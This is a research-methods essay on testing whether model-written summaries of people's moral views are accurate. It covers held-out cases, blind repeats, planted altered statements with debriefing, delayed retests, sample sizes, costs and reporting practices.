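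Sorensen and colleagues showed that written values can predict people's ratings, but not whether the people described would endorse them. They left how well represented people feel by their profiles for future work. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) instead uses numerical profiles, calculated from 959 Americans' answers to a 57-item questionnaire about 19 values. These profiles also need to be tested against people's verdicts on cases, since the scores may not match how people judge them.

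### Written instructions compared with choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's accounts of what they wanted with their choices. They asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The participants could look back at their choices while writing, and the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. They then made 13 more choices without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agent, so they had no reason to choose in line with their instructions.

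| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that a model wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Compared with no information, written instructions added 6 points to the agent's performance and the choices added 9. Just two informative past choices predicted as well as the instructions. The model's descriptions did well, which suggests that words can express most of what the choices reveal, but that people struggle to find them. The model also wrote about six times as much as the participants. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its descriptions did no better than the participants' instructions, so a model-written summary isn't reliably better.

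Participants also had to choose whether to give an agent their instructions or their past choices. Among those for whom one was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not clearly better than guessing. If people can't tell which of two accounts better predicts their choices, their endorsement of a single account is weak evidence that it predicts well. These choices involved lotteries rather than moral cases, though, and people may find it easier to explain why a lie was wrong than why they took a gamble.

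### Knowing what drives one's choices

The studies of stockbrokers and doctors described earlier, which used a method called policy capturing, mostly found that people had limited insight into their own judgments. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that much of the older research understated people's insight by assuming that everyone weighs every characteristic. When they fitted several models to each person's choices, only 40% of people seemed to do that. The rest used shortcuts, such as basing their choice on a single characteristic.

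In one set of experiments, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine characteristics, and then said how much weight they had given to each characteristic. The average correlation between the weights people stated and those calculated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Leaving out people who used only one characteristic and said so lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, so the high figures weren't due only to those people.

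Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that a stranger can't infer from the choices alone. This supports asking participants about a summary, because they may correctly reject a statement that fits all the verdicts the model was given.

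But these participants had an easier task than someone reading a moral summary. They saw the same nine characteristics on every trial and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. A story about a lying nurse doesn't come with a list of the features that might matter. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* found less self-knowledge in a more familiar kind of decision, the choice of a school. In 16% of 2,828 choices, parents would have picked a different school if they had used the weights they thought they were using. The two sets of weights picked the same school in the other 84%, so a summary can misdescribe a participant's reasons and still predict most of her verdicts.

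### Why vague summaries win endorsement and predict little

A vague statement such as "You value honesty, but you recognise that circumstances matter" suits almost everyone, so a predictor who reads it can only guess the person's case verdicts. If all six statements were this vague, everyone might endorse their summary, but it would predict their verdicts no better than a stranger's summary would.

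Asking for endorsement can make summaries vaguer. Suppose a participant objects to "Lying is acceptable when the truth would only cause pain". The model could revise the statement to specify which painful truths she thinks people should tell, or it could write "Lying is sometimes acceptable, depending on the situation". She is likely to accept the second version. A model that keeps rewriting until the participant agrees could easily produce statements like that, even if nobody intended it. Comparing the first draft with the endorsed version, as suggested above, would reveal the lost detail.

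No study seems to have measured both endorsement and prediction for vague and specific summaries of the same people. The closest is *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), which used models to derive two sets of ten principles for AI behaviour. The first set was based only on people's choices between AI responses, while the second also used the reasons people gave for their choices and what they said they valued in AI. The first set included "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user", which few people would oppose.

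When 50 people rated individual principles from two sets, both sets scored about 4.5 out of 5 for personal use, with no significant difference. When 51 others compared the complete sets, 41 preferred the second for themselves. Asking about one statement at a time can therefore produce high approval of both sets and hide a clear preference between them. Forer's students, by contrast, were more critical of single statements than of the whole sketch. It seems sensible to ask about both the single statements and the whole summary.

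Bell and colleagues' method of scoring principles can be adapted to detect vagueness. For each choice, a model decided which response better followed a principle, or marked the principle as not relevant. The score was the number of correct predictions divided by the number of relevant choices plus nine. Adding nine lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle with 150 correct predictions in 200 relevant choices scores 72%, while one with ten correct predictions in ten relevant choices scores 53%.

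In a summary study, predictors could say which statement they used for each case, or that none applied. Researchers would then report how often each statement applied and how often it was right. With only 20 held-out cases per person, the penalty of nine would dominate individual results, so reporting the two figures separately and averaging them across participants is clearer. Researchers could spot a vague statement because predictors would rarely use it, or would use it to justify opposite predictions.

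Bell and colleagues warn against treating a high predictive score as support, because the people whose choices produced the principles never saw them. A principle can also predict a choice for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a user wrote a message containing made-up words, and an annotator preferred the longer of two replies because the shorter one seemed dismissive. A principle favoring detailed replies would also have predicted this choice. Only a case in which the dismissive reply was the longer one could separate the two explanations, so researchers should include some held-out cases in which likely rival reasons lead to different verdicts.

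### What a mismatch can mean

In one held-out case, a father comes home from hospital and asks his daughter how his dog died. She says it died in its sleep, though in fact a car hit it. The participant's summary includes "Lying is acceptable when the truth would only cause pain", so the predictor says that she excused the daughter. She had condemned her. There are at least five possible explanations:

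- **The summary is wrong.** She excused the nurse because his patient was dying, and she doesn't think that sparing someone pain justifies a lie.
- **The verdict was a slip.** She misread the case or pressed the wrong button.
- **The predictor misapplied the statement.** She thinks the truth would have done some good, because the father blames himself for not taking the dog to a vet.
- **There is an unstated exception.** She thinks people should answer a direct question honestly.
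- **She has changed her mind.** She now thinks the daughter did nothing wrong.

The error model gives a rough estimate of how many mismatches are slips. If a summary fits a share *s* of a participant's settled verdicts, and each recorded verdict has a chance *e* of being a slip, the summary will match the recorded verdicts at a rate of *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e*. With a match rate of 75% and a slip rate of 6.4%, *s* is about 79%. In about 5% of cases, the summary fits the settled verdict but the recorded verdict is a slip. So of the five mismatches in an average participant's 20 cases, about one is a slip and the other four need another explanation.

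Researchers can first ask the participant to judge the case again without reminding her of the statement or her earlier verdict. They can then show her both and ask, "Which of these comes closest to what you think?"

| Participant's answer | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| "The statement isn't my view." | Wrong summary | Rewrite the statement |
| "I misread the case or chose the wrong answer." | Slip | Keep the statement |
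| "The statement doesn't cover this case." | Misapplied statement | Make the wording clearer |
| "The statement is right, but this case is an exception, because..." | Unstated exception | Add the exception and test it on new cases |
| "I held that view then, but I have changed my mind." | Rejected verdict | Record both views and ask why |

Her answer is evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Like the people in the Swedish moral survey who blamed themselves when they noticed a reversed statement, participants may call a verdict a slip because that is easier than telling the researchers that the summary is wrong. If participants attribute 60% of mismatches to slips when the error model implies 20%, many of them are probably making excuses for the summary. Real slips should also be rare in cases where participants gave the same verdict twice.

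Claims about exceptions need a stricter test, because a well-chosen exception can reconcile any statement with any verdict. If the participant says that direct questions are different, researchers can give her a few new cases, some with a direct question and some without. The exception belongs in the summary if it predicts her verdicts, but if she keeps needing new exceptions, the original statement was wrong.

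### Whether the verdict or the principle should give way

When a participant keeps the statement and rejects her earlier verdict, researchers must decide which of the two represents her. Moral philosophers have long debated a version of this question. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method in which people compare their judgments about cases with general principles and revise either one until they fit together, a result he called reflective equilibrium. Sorensen and colleagues loosely compare this to their own method, in which a model derives values from a person's ratings and the person can then edit those values.

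Rawls's method allows both verdicts and principles to be revised, but there is a good case for giving verdicts a lot of weight. People often agree with a principle before they have thought about what it would permit, and cases show them. In a summary study, the verdicts also came before the summary, so its wording can't have influenced them. Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or when they stand to gain. Researchers can similarly rely on verdicts that participants gave confidently in both rounds of the blind repeat. With a slip rate of 6.4%, about one such verdict in 200 would be a slip.

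But people can also give the same verdict each time because of a prejudice. Someone who twice condemns a leak by a foreign employee, and twice excuses the same leak by a local one, needs a principle to correct her verdicts. The philosopher Peter Singer objected to Rawls's method partly because he thought many of our judgments about cases may be remnants of discarded religious beliefs or old customs, and so are a poor standard for testing a moral theory. Richard Brandt added that making beliefs consistent does not support them if there was no reason to trust them in the first place. Evidence that verdicts shift with the wording of a case or the format of the answer strengthens both objections.

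Defenders of the method, notably Norman Daniels, reply that people should also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant facts about the world. An old prejudice is less likely to survive this wider review than a simple comparison of verdicts with one principle. This suggests that a summary study should show the participant at least one alternative statement that fits her verdicts better, as well as asking whether she wants to keep the one she endorsed.

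Her later commitment to a principle also deserves less trust here than it would in ordinary reflection, because a model wrote the principle and the researchers presented it as hers. They can test that commitment by showing her every held-out case where the principle conflicts with her verdict. If she abandons the principle at the second case, she probably hadn't understood what she was endorsing. Her claim to hold it is much stronger if she thinks through all five cases, still prefers the principle, and judges new cases by it several weeks later.

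The answer also depends on what the summary is for. If researchers want to know whether it describes the views she held when she gave her verdicts, they have to score it against those verdicts, including any she now rejects. If she could change them after reading the summary, an inaccurate summary could score well by persuading her. Her present view may matter more for deciding what an AI system should do for her in future. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither, and conclude that it depends on why the person changed. They recommend asking people for their reasons as well, because choices alone rarely reveal why a preference changed.

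Once a participant has revised her views, the old held-out cases can't test the new summary, because she has reconsidered them with the principle in front of her. She needs to judge new cases before she sees the revised summary.

Developers who give a model both a person's stated principles and a record of their choices may leave it to decide which to follow when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang tested this with cases where a participant's written instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

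## Combining the safeguards in one study

A study can use all four safeguards, but the order matters because they affect one another. A participant who has judged the nurse's case twice before reading the summary of her own views may catch errors she would otherwise have missed. Accepting an altered statement may change her verdicts at the retest. Researchers can deal with most of these problems by randomly assigning people to different versions of the procedure.

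### The order of the sessions

In the hypothetical study, the full schedule takes four weeks:

| Day | What participants do | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge all 40 cases | No feedback can have influenced these verdicts, and the model never receives 20 of them |
| 8 | Judge 20 cases again, then read the summary and accept or reject each statement | The second round is also free of feedback |
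| 15 | Judge the same 20 cases | The gap matches the one before the blind repeat |
| 29 | Judge the 20 cases once more, say whether they still endorse the summary, then learn about any altered statement | Debriefing can no longer affect the verdicts |

When a participant rejects a statement, researchers should record her objection and the wording she would prefer, but the model should not rewrite the statement until day 29. If it rewrote statements immediately, as in an ordinary study, people who objected more would read more feedback before the retest.

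Strandberg and colleagues also left debriefing until last, and they telephoned the people who missed the final session. They point out that earlier experiments on moral and political opinions couldn't show whether the changes lasted, because the researchers had debriefed participants soon afterwards.

### How the safeguards interfere

A blind repeat may help people catch more planted errors by strengthening their memory of their views. As Grassi and colleagues note, people can detect a false outcome only if they know and remember what they chose. But the direct evidence is limited. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people later recalled their exact original rating for 52% of the alterations they had detected and 43% of those they had missed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

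Leaving a week between the repeat and the summary might not remove the effect, since Blackwell and colleagues cite evidence that some priming effects last for weeks. Users of a real system will usually answer only once, so a catch rate measured after a blind repeat may overstate how often they would notice errors.

Accepting an altered answer sometimes affects people's later answers. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions, summarised the answers as a score, and asked again how they would vote. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, 92% of participants accepted the altered score, and voting intentions shifted. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political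 decisions*, used similar methods in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Researchers therefore can't correct for the alteration by subtracting a standard amount from the retest results. They need to measure the effect of a genuine summary on people who saw no altered statement.

Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't detected the change. A study could therefore ask participants how sure they are of each statement they accept. Lower confidence in the altered statements would suggest that some people had sensed a problem without objecting.

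Debriefing people before the retest would make its results hard to interpret. When researchers in the memory experiment told people that some of their ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals, people gave the altered rating only 3% of the time. A participant who learns on day 8 that one of her statements was altered may likewise try on day 15 to remember her old verdicts instead of judging the cases afresh.

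### Four groups

After day 1, the researchers randomly choose 75 of the 300 participants to skip the blind repeat. On day 8, once the others have judged their 20 cases again, the researchers randomly divide them into three more groups:

| Group | Blind repeat | What participants read on day 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Retest only | Yes | Nothing about their views |
| True summary | Yes | The six statements the model wrote |
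| Altered summary | Yes | Five of those statements and one altered statement |
| No repeat | No | The six statements the model wrote |

Participants in the no-repeat group should spend the same ten minutes on unrelated questions, for example about food or music. The groups then have the same number of sessions of the same length, so workload shouldn't cause more people to drop out of one group than another.

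The researchers should prepare an altered statement for everyone who does the blind repeat, before deciding who will read it, and mark the cases it bears on. This gives them matching cases in the first three groups. They can then make these comparisons:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Changed verdicts in the true-summary and retest-only groups | The effect of reading a genuine summary |
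| Changed verdicts on the marked cases in the altered-summary and true-summary groups | The effect of reading one altered statement instead of the genuine one |
| Endorsements and objections in the true-summary and no-repeat groups | The effect of the blind repeat on how people respond to a genuine summary |
| Objections to altered and correct statements in the altered-summary group | How well people's objections distinguish errors from correct statements |

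The no-repeat group is less informative about changed verdicts. The repeat could change people's views directly, or it could change how they respond to the summary. Separating these effects requires the full Solomon design, as used in *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training*. Here that would mean adding a fifth group that gets neither a repeat nor a summary.

The four groups also can't show whether the repeat raises the catch rate, because nobody in the no-repeat group reads an altered statement. Researchers could add a no-repeat group that does, but detecting a rise from 45% to 55% would take about 390 people in each of the two groups compared. Most studies should instead report that their catch rate comes from people who had answered twice.

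Results from the altered-summary group measure how well the procedure works, but a single altered statement is too weak a test to show how carefully any one participant reads. Even a participant who doesn't object to several alterations may have noticed them. In Wu's experiment, nine annotators never objected to a swap but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

As in the political experiments, the researchers should compare the retest verdicts of whole groups, rather than comparing people who accepted the altered statement with people who objected to it. Random assignment also lets them apply the catch rate to the true-summary group, whose members read the same kind of summary under the same conditions.

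The retest-only group can also take the decoy test after giving its last verdicts on day 29, because its members will still not have read their summaries. With 75 people instead of 300, the margin of error on the share who recognise their summary doubles to about 14 points.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose that 12% of verdicts change in the retest-only group, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 20% in another group. They want an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) with a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. If all verdicts were independent, the number they would need in each group is:

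*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.12)² ≈ 326

Someone who changes one verdict is more likely to change others, so verdicts from the same person are not independent. With *m* verdicts per person and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the researchers need to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 20 cases and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 945 verdicts, which requires 48 people, and the researchers should recruit 57 per group to allow for 15% dropout.

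The answer depends on the correlation, which researchers can estimate from a pilot, and on how many cases the comparison uses:

| Cases per person | Correlation | People per group who finish | People per group to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 32 | 38 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 48 | 57 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 79 | 93 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 106 | 125 |

The last row applies to the altered statement, which may bear on only four of the 20 cases. Analysing all 20 wouldn't help. If changes rose from 12% to 20% on four cases and stayed at 12% on the other 16, the overall rate would rise only to 13.6%. Detecting that increase would take nearly 1,000 people per group.

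With 75 people per group, of whom about 64 finish, the study could reliably detect a rise in reversals from 12% to about 19% using all 20 cases, or to about 23% using four. That may be just enough to detect the effect of the altered statement, since alterations in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments raised reversals a week later by 10 and 14 points. It is probably not enough to detect the effect of the genuine summary, which may make verdicts slightly steadier. Detecting a fall from 7% to 4% would require about 900 independent verdicts per group, nearly three times as many as detecting a rise from 12% to 20%.

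The catch rate is also imprecise. With 75 people, a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 11 points. If participants object to 9% of the model's statements and 5% of correct ones, as in the earlier example, the model's estimated error rate could range from 8% to 14% for this reason alone. Researchers who mainly want the catch rate should put more people in the altered-summary group.

An allowance of 15% for dropout may be too small. In *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health*, another four-group experiment, researchers planned for 10% to 20% dropout and lost 13 of 120 people. But if a study lost or excluded people at the rate Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did, it would have to recruit 77 per group to finish with 48.

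### What recent studies left out

No elicitation study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used all four safeguards. Shang and colleagues came closer than most. Their participants rated themselves before seeing the model's ratings, and also ranked three unlabelled replies in each of ten workplace scenarios. Replies based on the model's profile came first 42.5% of the time, generic replies 32.5%, and replies based on the person's own ratings 25%. However, the model had excerpts from participants' real conversations when it wrote the profile-based replies, so their success doesn't depend on the model's ratings alone.

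In 73 of 411 reviews (18%), participants changed their self-rating to the model's or to a compromise between the two. Some of these ratings might have changed anyway, and a blind repeat would have shown roughly how many. The researchers could also have altered a few of the model's ratings to see whether participants moved just as readily towards a wrong one.

A much larger study of AI writing shows that people can endorse a text that misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about their political opinions. A model then wrote its own versions, which participants could edit until they reflected their views. Participants left 77% of these unedited and preferred the model's version to their own 63% of the time. In about half of those cases, they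 said it reflected their opinion better. But readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers' views as 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, when they read the AI versions. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

In a follow-up experiment, warnings about such distortions didn't make people edit more. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept the text. But people who know that AI tends to exaggerate may still miss the exaggeration in a particular paragraph. Researchers could test this by deliberately exaggerating some paragraphs and recording how often writers tone them down.

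In *GRAVITY* (2025), GPT-4o predicted whether people would agree with statements about values. The researchers showed five predictions to each of 120 people. The participants agreed with 84% of the predictions, and the researchers reported this figure as the model's accuracy. But people might also have agreed with many wrong predictions. Asking them to respond to the statements before seeing the predictions would have avoided this problem.

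Some studies test how well models predict people's answers but don't ask people to endorse a summary of their views. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) asked over 2,000 people more than 500 questions each and repeated some tasks. People's answers to the repeated tasks agreed 81.7% on average. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), models given these data predicted answers with 71.7% accuracy. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) had a model infer people's privacy values from a role-playing game, then compared its predictions with their answers to ten yes-or-no questions a few days later. The study didn't repeat those questions, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the model's error came from people answering inconsistently.

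| Study | Blind repeat | Altered feedback | Delayed retest after feedback | Test against other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | No | No | No | Blind ranking of replies |
| Yun and colleagues | No | No | No | Blind comparison with opposite and random profiles |
| Röttger and colleagues | No | No | No | Ratings by readers who did not know the source |
| Blair and colleagues | No | No | No | Labels that participants gave after the dialogue |
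| Wu | No | Yes | No | None |
| Keswani and colleagues | Yes | No | No feedback given | Predictions of each person's other choices |
| *Twin-2K-500* | Yes | No | No feedback given | Predictions of held-out answers |

No study in this table first measured how much people's answers varied and then asked them to judge a description of their views. The two studies with a blind repeat gave people no such description.

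### What each safeguard costs

The estimates below are for 300 participants, at half a minute per case and $12 an hour. They leave out staff time and the pilot needed to write realistic errors.

| Safeguard | Participant time and pay | Extra sessions | Deception | Dropout | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind repeat of 20 cases | 50 hours, $600 | None if the summary already needs a second session | None | Some people leave before reading a summary | Simple |
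| One altered statement for 75 people | About 6 hours, $75 | None | Yes, with debriefing | A few may withdraw their data | Moderate, but the alterations take care to write |
| Two delayed retests | 100 hours, $1,200 | Two | None, but any debriefing has to wait | Highest | Moderate, with a control group |
| 20 held-out cases and human predictors | 150 hours, $1,800 | None | None | None for verdicts given on day 1 | Most demanding |

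The total is about $3,700, roughly what Shang and colleagues and Yun and colleagues together paid their 40 participants, at $100 and about $84 each. With 300 participants, the number of sessions and the resulting dropout are probably greater obstacles than the payments.

### Which safeguard to keep on a small budget

If the purpose is to fit an AI system to people's views, researchers should prioritize the held-out cases. An inaccurate summary will make the system behave wrongly no matter how many people endorse it. Held-out cases also require no deception or extra session. A blind repeat should come next, because it shows how accurate the summary's predictions could have been.

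The repeat can be small. *Addressing recall bias in (post-)conflict data collection and analysis*, based on a health survey in Colombia, recommends repeating only questions that represent the whole survey or are essential to the analysis. Repeating eight cases instead of 20 with 300 people would take 20 hours in total and cost $240. This would still be enough to estimate a baseline disagreement of 12% to within about two percentage points.

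Researchers who want to claim that people knowingly approved their summaries should first test whether people object to errors, because good predictions don't show that anyone read the statements. Showing 60 or 75 people an altered statement would give a rough answer. If an ethics committee won't allow deception, an announced alteration is the next best option.

A study of whether feedback changes people's views most needs the delayed retest and a control group. One retest after a week is enough for a first study. Researchers can save more by replacing the retest-only group with control statements, on other topics, that are withheld from each participant. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, cites a comparison by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston in which within-person designs like this gave similar results to separate groups and were much more precise.

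### Interpreting the results together

These invented results come from three studies with a baseline disagreement of 12%:

| Result | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who endorse their summary | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Altered statements to which people object | 12% | 12% | 60% |
| Correct statements to which people object | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Held-out verdicts predicted from the person's own summary | 63% | 77% | 64% |
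| Held-out verdicts predicted from someone else's summary | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Final verdicts that match the summary, among people who read it | 65% | 78% | 76% |
| Final verdicts that match the summary, among people who did not | 63% | 77% | 64% |

The high endorsement rate in Study 1 is almost worthless as evidence, because people object to altered statements only slightly more often than to correct ones. The 12% catch rate for altered statements is only nine objections from 75 people, so the true rate may be barely above the false-alarm rate. The summaries also predict little more than a stranger's would, covering about 9% of the gap between 60% and the ceiling of 93.6%. They may be wrong or merely vague. The researchers can find out which by checking how predictors used each statement, but they shouldn't fit an AI system to these summaries.

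People in Study 2 are just as poor at catching errors, but their summaries cover about half of the gap. A developer could reasonably use the summaries while continuing to test them on new cases, but should not say that users have checked them, because the evidence for their accuracy comes from the predictions.

Study 3 is harder to interpret. People catch most of the altered statements, yet endorse summaries that predict their earlier verdicts poorly. This may be because the model's own errors are subtler than the planted ones. But the summaries also seem to have changed people's views, since final verdicts match the summary 76% of the time among people who read it and 64% among people who didn't. Comparing this shift with the shift towards altered statements would help show how much of it came from the label "your view". The researchers should report that the summaries described people's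 earlier views badly, and collect verdicts on new cases before using the summaries.

### What to decide in advance and report

Before collecting data, researchers should choose one main comparison and calculate the sample size for it. They should write down what counts as an objection, which cases each altered statement bears on, how they will handle missing sessions and when they will debrief people. They should also decide which baseline to compare the predictions with.

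Rules for excluding people need particular care because they can change a study's results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined people's ratings of AI responses. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgment of whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether answers are real preferences before combining them. But a researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could influence which view won. Because inconsistent people also have views, a study that excludes them should report its results with and without them.

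A published report should give the exact wording of the endorsement question. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) asked people whether an AI summary captured their view "well enough", and only those who answered "no" got a box to edit it. That wording makes it easy to accept a summary with small errors. The study's materials also list the first rating of agreement with the political statement after this check, so reading the summary could have influenced the rating.

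The report should give the catch rate along with the false-alarm rate, the kinds of errors planted and how late an objection could come and still count. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, counting later reports more than tripled the catch rate. Margins of error should allow for repeated answers from the same person. For example, Wu's 18 objections came from only 11 annotators.

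Researchers should also report how many people dropped out of each group and at which session, which model and instructions produced the summaries, and whether they removed every altered statement before anyone used the data. If they skipped a safeguard, they should name the explanation they can't rule out as a result. Without a delayed retest, for instance, they can't say whether people still held the endorsed view a week later.
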